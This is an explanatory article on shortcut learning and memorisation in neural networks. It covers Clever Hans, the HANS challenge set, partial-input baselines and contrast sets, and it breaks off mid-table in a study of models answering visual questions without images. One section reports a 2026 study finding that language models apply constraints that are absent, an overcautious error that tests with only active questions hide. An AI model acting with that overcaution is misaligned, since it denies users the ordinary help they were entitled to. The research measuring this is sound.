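# Shortcut Learning and Memorisation in Neural Networks

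## What shortcuts, memorisation and general solutions are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The rule it follows comes from a training procedure that sets the parameters using examples, not from a programmer, and it may not be the rule the developers wanted. Shortcut learning is a common form of this mismatch, in which the network learns a rule that scores well on the usual test but fails when conditions change. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, so it does well on ordinary photographs of cows and badly on a cow standing on a beach. Memorisation is a different fault, in which the network stores its training examples, or something close to them, and uses what it has stored to produce its answers.

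Researchers described such failures for years under separate names. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many of them share an underlying cause, and used a scheme of decision rules to define a shortcut. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), still found separate lines of research on the same problem under the names "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounders", and based its definition on the 2020 one.

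### Training and testing

Training usually starts from random parameters. The procedure feeds the network an example, such as a photograph, and compares the output with the correct answer, called the label. A formula called the loss function turns the error into a single number, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce that number. The procedure then repeats with the next example. Nothing in this loop specifies how to get the answer. A network learning to sort waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

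Developers keep back part of the data, the held-out test set, to measure how well the network does on examples it was not trained on. They normally split the data at random, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and this is called an in-distribution test. A network that passes it can still fail an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as drawings when the network was trained on photographs.

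A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Almost all such models are transformers, a design whose attention layers relate each word to the other words around it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The parameters take up about 32 gigabytes on disk and the text about 7 terabytes, so the model has plenty of room for parts of the text but not for a full copy.

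### A nested set of rules

Geirhos and colleagues explain their scheme with the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

The widest set in the scheme contains every possible decision rule, including useless ones. For example, the rule "answer *star* if the picture has a white pixel" doesn't fit the training data, because moons have white pixels too. The rules that do fit the training data form a smaller set within the first. Some of these overfit, meaning that they give wrong answers on new pictures from the same source. The remaining rules, which also pass an in-distribution test, form a third set within the second.

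At least three different rules can classify the stars and moons correctly on in-distribution data. A network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or location. Because these rules give the same answers on that data, no in-distribution test can separate them, however large it is, but out-of-distribution tests can. The pixel count fails when the objects' sizes are randomised, and the location rule fails when the objects are moved to other corners. Only the shape rule works in both cases. It is the rule a human would have had in mind, and it forms the innermost set, the intended solution.

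When Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on the problem, it did well on new pictures with the usual layout but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned the location rule. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this rule. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the data.

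A cue is an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the corner a star sits in. A heuristic is a simple rule that is right for many inputs of a task and wrong for others. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual in-distribution test but fails when conditions change in ways the task allows, so it lies outside the innermost set. A general solution is a procedure that gives right answers over the whole range of inputs the task covers, including kinds absent from training. It need not resemble what a person does, so a network that adds any two numbers correctly by an unusual method still has a general solution to addition.

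### Rules and recall

The clearest demonstration of memorisation comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which replaced the labels of training images with random ones. This removed any relation between image and label, so there was no rule to learn. Standard networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their test error was 90%, the same as guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares this with training on the true labels, where the same networks reach low error on both training and test images. A network can therefore get a perfect training score either by learning a rule or by only storing the training examples.

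A pure memoriser fits the training data and fails the in-distribution test, unless the training data contained the test items or close copies of them (contamination).

A shortcut differs in kind from the recall of single examples because it is a rule. It uses a feature that many inputs share, so it applies to inputs the network has never seen. The grass rule, for example, will label new photographs, so it does generalise, though not in the way anyone wanted. Recall depends on how closely a new input matches a particular stored example.

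*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a small test in which learners that form rules respond differently from learners that compare new items with stored examples. In an illustrative version with colours and shapes, a learner sees a red circle labelled "dax", and a blue square and a blue circle that share a different label. It must then label a red square. A learner that forms a rule answers "dax" because of the colour, since circles occur under both labels and shape therefore doesn't determine the label. A learner that compares the red square with its stored examples finds one match in colour (the red circle) and one in shape (the blue square), and has no reason to prefer either. The blue circle, which showed that shape doesn't determine the label, has no effect on this comparison because it shares neither colour nor shape with the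 red square.

With language models the line is harder to draw, since a correct output is not in itself a sign of recall. A model can add two numbers it has never seen together. Morris and colleagues give the case of a training text that contains the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them or worked them out. Their proposal is to count bits. Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained model, $\theta$ for a reference model that approximates the true source of the data, and $H^K(x \mid \cdot)$ for the length of the shortest description of an example $x$ for someone who already has the models after the bar. The unintended memorisation of $x$ is then

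$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H^K(x \mid \theta) - H^K(x \mid (\theta, \hat\theta)).$$

This is the reduction in description length that the trained model provides beyond what general knowledge of the subject provides. If the reference model can do arithmetic, it already gives the digits of 2<sup>100</sup> a short description, so the difference is close to zero. The reference model can't shorten the description of a string of random digits, so any reduction must come from the trained model having stored the string.

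The shortest description is not computable, so Morris and colleagues estimate its length from the probabilities the models assign to the text. For real text, their reference is a larger model trained on a much wider set of data that includes the smaller model's data. If the reference model has itself memorised a passage, the measure counts that passage as generalisation.

### A cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time

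Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a cue agrees with the correct label in 95% of cases. Let $p$ be the share of test items on which the cue agrees, $a$ a rule's accuracy on those items, and $b$ its accuracy on the exceptions. The rule's score is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

A rule that uses only the cue has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its score is $p$. It gets 95% on a test from the same source, 50% on a test where the cue agrees half the time, and 0% on a test where the cue always disagrees. Here is how it compares with three other rules.

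| Rule | Cue agrees on 95% of items | Cue agrees on 50% | Cue never agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the cue, makes 5% errors everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Always right where the cue agrees, right on 60% of exceptions | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| Recalls training examples, guesses on new ones | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the ordinary test, the pure shortcut and the slightly error-prone use of the intended feature get the same score. The mixed rule scores higher than both, even though it relies heavily on the cue. The rules' different reliance on the cue becomes visible only when the share of exceptions increases.

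The last column gives the clearest evidence of whether a network follows the cue. A score near 0% has hardly any other explanation, whereas a score of 50% on a balanced test could also come from guessing. Researchers therefore build test sets from items on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did for language inference with HANS in 2019.

The cue rule gets 5% of the training examples wrong, and training to correct those errors could lead the network to the intended rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using an artificial problem where the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% at test. They scaled the cue up to make it easier to learn than the intended feature. When the inputs contained nothing else, the model learned the cue first, then moved to the intended feature to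 get the exceptions right, and did well on new data. When each input also carried its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions one by one. Its training error went to zero and, with no errors left to correct, it kept following the cue on new data.

So a network can both use a shortcut and memorise training examples, and the memorisation can hide the shortcut. The setting is very simple (the accompanying proof covers a linear model), and experiments are needed to show how far the result carries over to large networks.

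### The horse Clever Hans

The controls for telling such cases apart are older than neural networks. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported his findings in his 1907 book, *Clever Hans*.

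Pfungst first tested whether Hans needed the questioner to know the answer. When Hans had to tap out a numeral on a card, he was right in 98% of tests if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% if nobody present had. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the test with the totals known, he got 29 of 31 right. The horse evidently needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that he got it by sight. He was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not.

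The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then deliberately gave the cue at the wrong moment. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

Researchers now test networks in much the same way. They remove the information a real solution would need, block the suspected cue, or make the cue point to a wrong answer. They also still face a problem that Pfungst had: a control that removes only part of a cue can make a shortcut look like an ability. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 tests. Anyone who counted them as "not seen", as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.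 The gap between score and ability is the subject of a long debate about performance and competence.

### What counts as the intended rule

Hans is an easy case because everyone agrees on what addition is, but the task is often less clear. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to the task, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation. Someone has to decide which features are relevant, and that depends on the purpose. For a classifier that should identify birds by their own characteristics, the water in the background is a spurious feature. If the purpose were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious, even though the images and labels could be the same. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the intended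 solution as being "in the eye of the beholder".

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation does not hold on new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is socially or ethically harmful (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could count in more than one category. Only 4% used the causal definition that statisticians would expect. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition.

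The most popular criterion for a shortcut, failure on new data, is incomplete. Bell and Wang observe that no rule holds on every conceivable distribution, so if failure on *some* new data were enough, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers who call a rule a shortcut therefore have to say which changes in conditions they mean and why the task includes them.

The other difficulty is that a cue can predict well in one setting and badly in another. Some cues are stable even though they are not causes. Brightness at night does not cause tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicts tides from night-time light might do reasonably well. Similarly, a water background can help identify waterbirds in new pictures because waterbirds spend more time on water. Other cues are accidents of how the data was collected. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a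 photographer's signature, the signature identifies waterbirds in that dataset but is useless for pictures from elsewhere.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut can depend on what the model is used for. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring objects usually belong to the same class, so context improves predictions on average but worsens them for objects that differ from their neighbours. The condition of nearby houses is useful evidence for estimating damage across a district after a disaster, but a rescue team that wants to know about one particular house needs a model that bases its prediction on that house.

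## Tests built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer

A challenge set is a test set built so that a named heuristic gives the wrong answer on known items. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They used this set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test models trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 training pairs. Each pair is labelled *entailment* (the premise implies the hypothesis), *contradiction*, or *neutral* (everything else).

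### Three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that such models rely on whether the hypothesis reuses material from the premise and make little use of what the sentences mean. They described three versions of this heuristic, each a special case of the one above it in the table. A constituent is a complete phrase or clause in the grammatical structure of a sentence.

| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Right | Wrong |
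|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| is a constituent of the premise (constituent) | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

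In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic, so each heuristic is right on 89% to 95% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A network can get these right by learning that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for every other pair.

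The exceptions are also very rare. In a test of 10,000 pairs with the same mix as the training set, about seven would contradict lexical overlap. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, so its MNLI score would be almost no evidence of how it handles such pairs.

HANS consists of 30,000 pairs in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They also controlled for other explanations of a failure. Any noun in the core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject of any verb, so a model can't find the answer by judging whether the hypothesis sounds likely. If a template uses a verb in a particular construction, such as "believed" followed by a clause,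 the verb appears in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

### What the models did

The four models differ in how they represent a sentence. Decomposable Attention has no information about word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical parse. BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing on HANS would give 50%.

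| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Scores this far below 50% exclude guessing. The models answered "entailment" to nearly every pair, as they would if they followed the heuristics.

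BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates. It got 39% on conjunctions, where the correct answer is that "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 0% on subject-object swaps, such as the doctors and the lawyer in the table of heuristics. It correctly labelled a clause after "if" or "unless" as not implied about half the time, but never did so for the main clause of such a sentence, which need not be true either.

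BERT answered "entailment" for 77% of the conjunctions where the hypothesis follows and 61% of those where it doesn't. It barely told the two apart, which makes its 39% accuracy on the second group less impressive. It did better with subordinate clauses, accepting all of those after words like "because", where the clause must be true, and half of those after words like "unless", where it need not be.

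McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample of HANS. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their errors.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

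A model could fail HANS because it can't represent the relevant grammar, or because training on MNLI did too little to make it use that grammar. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues retrained the four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99% on each. Before retraining, ESIM had scored only 1% or 2% on cases where the heuristics fail, so its design had not caused the failure. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on cases where lexical overlap fails. This failure clearly does come from the model's design, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

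The retrained models might just have learned the templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those six. These are some of the results for BERT, in per cent.

| Withheld template | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI only | With the other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
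| Adverbs such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after words like "unless" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after words like "because" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passive, roles reversed in the hypothesis | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, roles kept | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

The retraining worked for the adverbs, since BERT handled both kinds correctly without having seen either in the added data. It failed for the passives. McCoy and colleagues had withheld the valid passives but left the invalid ones in the training data, from which BERT probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. After the retraining, BERT also rejected nearly every clause of the type that includes "unless" and "because". This gave a good result for "unless" alone, but BERT told the two kinds of clause apart less well than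 before.

The extra training also helped BERT with another kind of sentence, but mostly when the sentences were short. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), its accuracy on the invalid pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT is good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT still scored 0% on subject-object swaps, so it had apparently not learned from MNLI how this information affects inference. Model design also matters, since SPINN did better than ESIM on subsequences and constituents after training on the same data.

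Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a general diagnostic. They fine-tune a failing model on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original test. If the performance gap between the two closes, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If the gap remains, the model itself may be the problem. A drop on the original test suggests that the challenge data differs from the original in some further way, such as its balance of labels. Some of the challenge sets they examined stopped being difficult after slight exposure, while others stayed hard. However, the HANS results for withheld templates show that a gap can close without the model having learned the intended rule.

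*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models score better on challenge sets because they generalise from the few counterexamples in ordinary training data. When these counterexamples were too scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. So the 261 counterexamples in MNLI matter, and how much a model learns from them depends on its pretraining. This is consistent with the fault lying partly in the data and partly in the model.

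### A hundred runs of the same training

The HANS scores above come from a single trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the results vary. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the classifier, the small final layer that outputs the label.

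On MNLI, the 100 copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. But on the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, they ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

The 0% on subject-object swaps in the original study was therefore partly bad luck. The variation also weakens some comparisons between models. BERT scored 16% on constituents and SPINN scored 11%, but the difference means little because other copies of BERT score anywhere from 3% to 24%. The general finding still holds, since the best of the 100 copies got only 14% where the subsequence heuristic fails, and even 66% on subject-object swaps is only a little better than guessing.

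To explain the spread, McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end in many parameter settings that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one it reaches depends on chance. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that do fairly well on lexical overlap and those that fail badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Since both kinds of copy do equally well on MNLI, the training objective does not favour the better one.

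### Balanced and edited test items

HANS uses artificial sentences, but researchers can also build challenge items by editing an existing test, as Niven and Kao (2019) did in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In the task they studied, a model reads a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects the reason to the claim. BERT's best run got 77%, three points below untrained people. But in 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time in those items.

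Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched to the other warrant. Every word in the warrants then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. On this version, BERT's best run got 53%, close to guessing. The drop shows that BERT had depended on cues in the warrants, but doesn't identify which ones.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts on any dataset make small changes to its test items that usually change the correct answer, such as rewording a question so that "yes" becomes "no". They made these contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to about 25 percentage points lower on them than on the originals. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the model RoBERTa fell from 86% to 71%, and it got every version of an item right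 only 59% of the time. Because the experts don't need a particular shortcut in mind, contrast sets can reveal ones that nobody suspected, but a low score doesn't identify the shortcut.

### Newer language models on HANS

BERT still fails HANS when trained in the usual way. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), it averaged 52% accuracy over ten runs. It got this near-chance score by answering "entailment" on 95% of the items rather than by guessing. *UNMASK* (2026) reports almost the same overall accuracy, but only 10% on the items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

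Larger models do better. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MNLI pairs and reported results for the two halves of HANS separately. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o with instructions only and no fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from 2025, prompted with a few worked examples.

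| Model | MNLI | HANS, all items | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84 | 52 | 10 (lexical overlap only) |
| Gemma 3 1B | not given | 52 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92–93 | 70 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 | 72 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 82 | not given |

The MNLI scores of Llama and Qwen are for two labels, which is easier than the usual three. Both models got over 99% of the HANS items right where the heuristics give the correct answer, so they still lean heavily towards "entailment". Gao and colleagues also put a written warning against the three heuristics in front of every training example. Tested without the warning, Llama scored 42% instead of 39%, and Qwen scored 43% instead of 45%.

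A higher HANS score doesn't necessarily mean better inference. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o answer "non-entailment" more often. That helps on HANS, where the usual error is answering "entailment" too often.

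All these models are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so their scores don't establish how well those models would do. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a high score from a model trained on web text could be partly due to test examples in its training data.

### "The Model Says Walk"

A newer study applies the same design to everyday advice. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They have to drive, because the car must be there. The suspected heuristic is that short distances are for walking. In a follow-up evaluation of 53 models, only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

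Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, argue that even a correct answer is weak evidence here. A model might answer "drive" because it has registered where the car needs to be, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to all such questions. The two come apart if the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, since walking is then the better choice. Li and colleagues therefore ask each question in an active version, where the hidden constraint applies, and a removed version, where it does not. Let $p_A$ and $p_R$ be the rates at which a model chooses the action that the constraint would require, such as driving, in the active and removed versions. They define selectivity as

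$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always outputs "drive" gets 100% on the active questions but has a selectivity of zero. BERT's selectivity for conjunctions in HANS is 0.16 (77% minus 61%).

Selectivity can also go on the same scale as accuracy, as the average of the scores on the two versions, $\tfrac12(p_A + 1 - p_R)$. Accuracy on active questions alone exceeds this average by

$$\tfrac12\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big),$$

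which is half the difference between the rate of applying the constraint where it is absent and the rate of missing it where it is present. A test with only active questions therefore flatters any model whose main fault is excessive caution.

Li and colleagues first examined seven open models whose answer probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. A model that applied the constraint correctly would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The constraint only shifted the car wash curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models still preferred walking in all phrasings of the original question. The seventh,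 GPT-OSS-120B, got it right because it had only a weak preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

They then wrote 100 scenarios in which a very small edit removes the constraint. In one, a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a scenario was kept only if at least four agreed on the answer. The researchers tested ten models, in versions available in July 2026. These are four of them, with the human raters for comparison.

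| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every active question correctly but ranked only fourth in selectivity. The car-wash type of constraint, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest, with models choosing the right action in 73% of active questions, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types.

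Pairing also changed how well remedies appeared to work. On an earlier, looser benchmark by the same researchers, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between a prompt and no prompt showed a reliable gain, of 0.04.

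The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. Even so, the best models perform close to the raters. Their remaining failures are partial, unlike the near-total failures of 2019.

### Limits of the design

A systematic failure can have causes other than the suspected heuristic. Every hypothesis in HANS reuses the words of its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, unfamiliar sentence would produce the same results as one that checks for overlap. Researchers need to vary the overlap while keeping the rest fixed to separate these explanations. Naik and colleagues had already done this in 2018 by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. They too found signs of an overlap heuristic.

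Some HANS sentences are also hard to parse. In "The managers heard the secretary resigned", it is easy to mistake "the secretary" for the object of "heard", and people make similar mistakes in psycholinguistic experiments. A model that gets such an item wrong may have misread the grammar rather than ignored it. Subject-object swaps are better evidence that a model ignores grammar, because they can't be misread in this way.

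Passing such a test rules out only the shortcut that its items contradict, and only for the kinds of sentence it includes. After training on all 30 templates, the ESIM model scored 100% on items where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen withheld the templates for sentences with relative clauses from training, it scored 4% on those sentences, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw".

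## Tests that withhold the information a task needs

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each test item, such as the hypothesis of an NLI pair without the premise, or a question about an X-ray without the X-ray. It can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, whereas researchers must already suspect a particular heuristic to build a challenge set. If the answer depends on the missing part, the model can score no higher than it would by always giving the most common answer. A higher score has to come from cues in the remaining part or from memorised test items. Pfungst relied on the same logic when he gave Hans sums whose totals nobody present knew.

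### Hypotheses without premises, choices without questions

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 67% on SNLI, an NLI dataset based on photo captions, and 53% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about a third on either dataset. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model scored 69% on SNLI and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten.

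The cues came from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write a hypothesis for each label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something, so words like "nobody" and "never" became a sign of contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "outdoors", and neutral ones often added a detail that the premise didn't mention. Gururangan and colleagues then found that models given both sentences did much worse on the test items their classifier had got wrong than on those it had got right. This would be expected if the models used the same cues, although those items may also be harder in other ways.

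Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the answer choices without the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks, the model did better than always picking the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test items did not seem to fully explain these scores. The models could sometimes infer the question from the choices. Someone who reads "because the Earth's axis is tilted" and "because the Earth is closer to the Sun" can guess that the question is about the seasons, and then answer it. This takes knowledge and some reasoning, so a high score without the question may not come from a crude cue.

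### A test for single words

A partial-input baseline measures the combined effect of all the cues in the part it receives, but doesn't identify them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical standard that applies to one feature at a time. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label by itself. With $k$ possible labels and $x_i$ for the feature, this means

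$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{k} \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

The argument for this standard is that context can change what any word contributes. "Never" can appear in a sentence that follows from the premise as easily as in one that contradicts it, so a model shouldn't be able to predict the answer from "never" alone.

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a dataset with three labels, and 180 of them (45%) have the label *entailment*. The standard predicts 33.3%. To check whether chance could explain the difference, divide it by its standard error:

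$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 400}} \approx 4.95.$$

If the word had no connection with the label, a deviation this large in either direction would occur less than once in a million times. A researcher who tests 10,000 words will find some large deviations by chance, so the threshold should be higher. The word still passes a strict correction at the 1% level, which requires a $z$ of about 4.89.

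The $z$ value measures how sure we can be that a correlation exists, not how useful it is to a model. With 40 examples, the same 45% gives a $z$ of 1.57, which is weak evidence. With 40,000 examples, a share of 34.5% gives 4.95 again, but a model that used this word to predict entailment would do barely better than guessing. Large datasets will therefore contain many words that fail the test, and only some of them will be useful to a model.

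Gardner and colleagues' standard is also very strict. In a representative sample of film reviews, "excellent" appears mostly in positive ones, and a model that learns this has learned something true about English. The standard makes more sense for data meant to test understanding, where a model should have to combine the word with its context.

### Visual questions without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, a study from Stanford University, removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding, three of them medical. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all frontier models of 2025. The prompts stayed the same and did not mention that the image was missing. To compare the results, they defined

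$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

However, the mirage score makes no allowance for guessing. A model that gets 80% on yes/no questions with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 62.5%, even though it has lost everything it knew. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without images, $a_1$ the accuracy with them and $c$ the accuracy of a guesser, a fairer measure is

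$$\frac{a_0 - c}{a_1 - c},$$

which is zero in this example. The table applies both measures to figures that Asadi and colleagues give for a microscopy benchmark (MicroVQA) and a general medical one (MedXpertQA-MM). Both use five answer options, so $c$ is 20%. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
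| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 62 | 44 | 71 | 57 |
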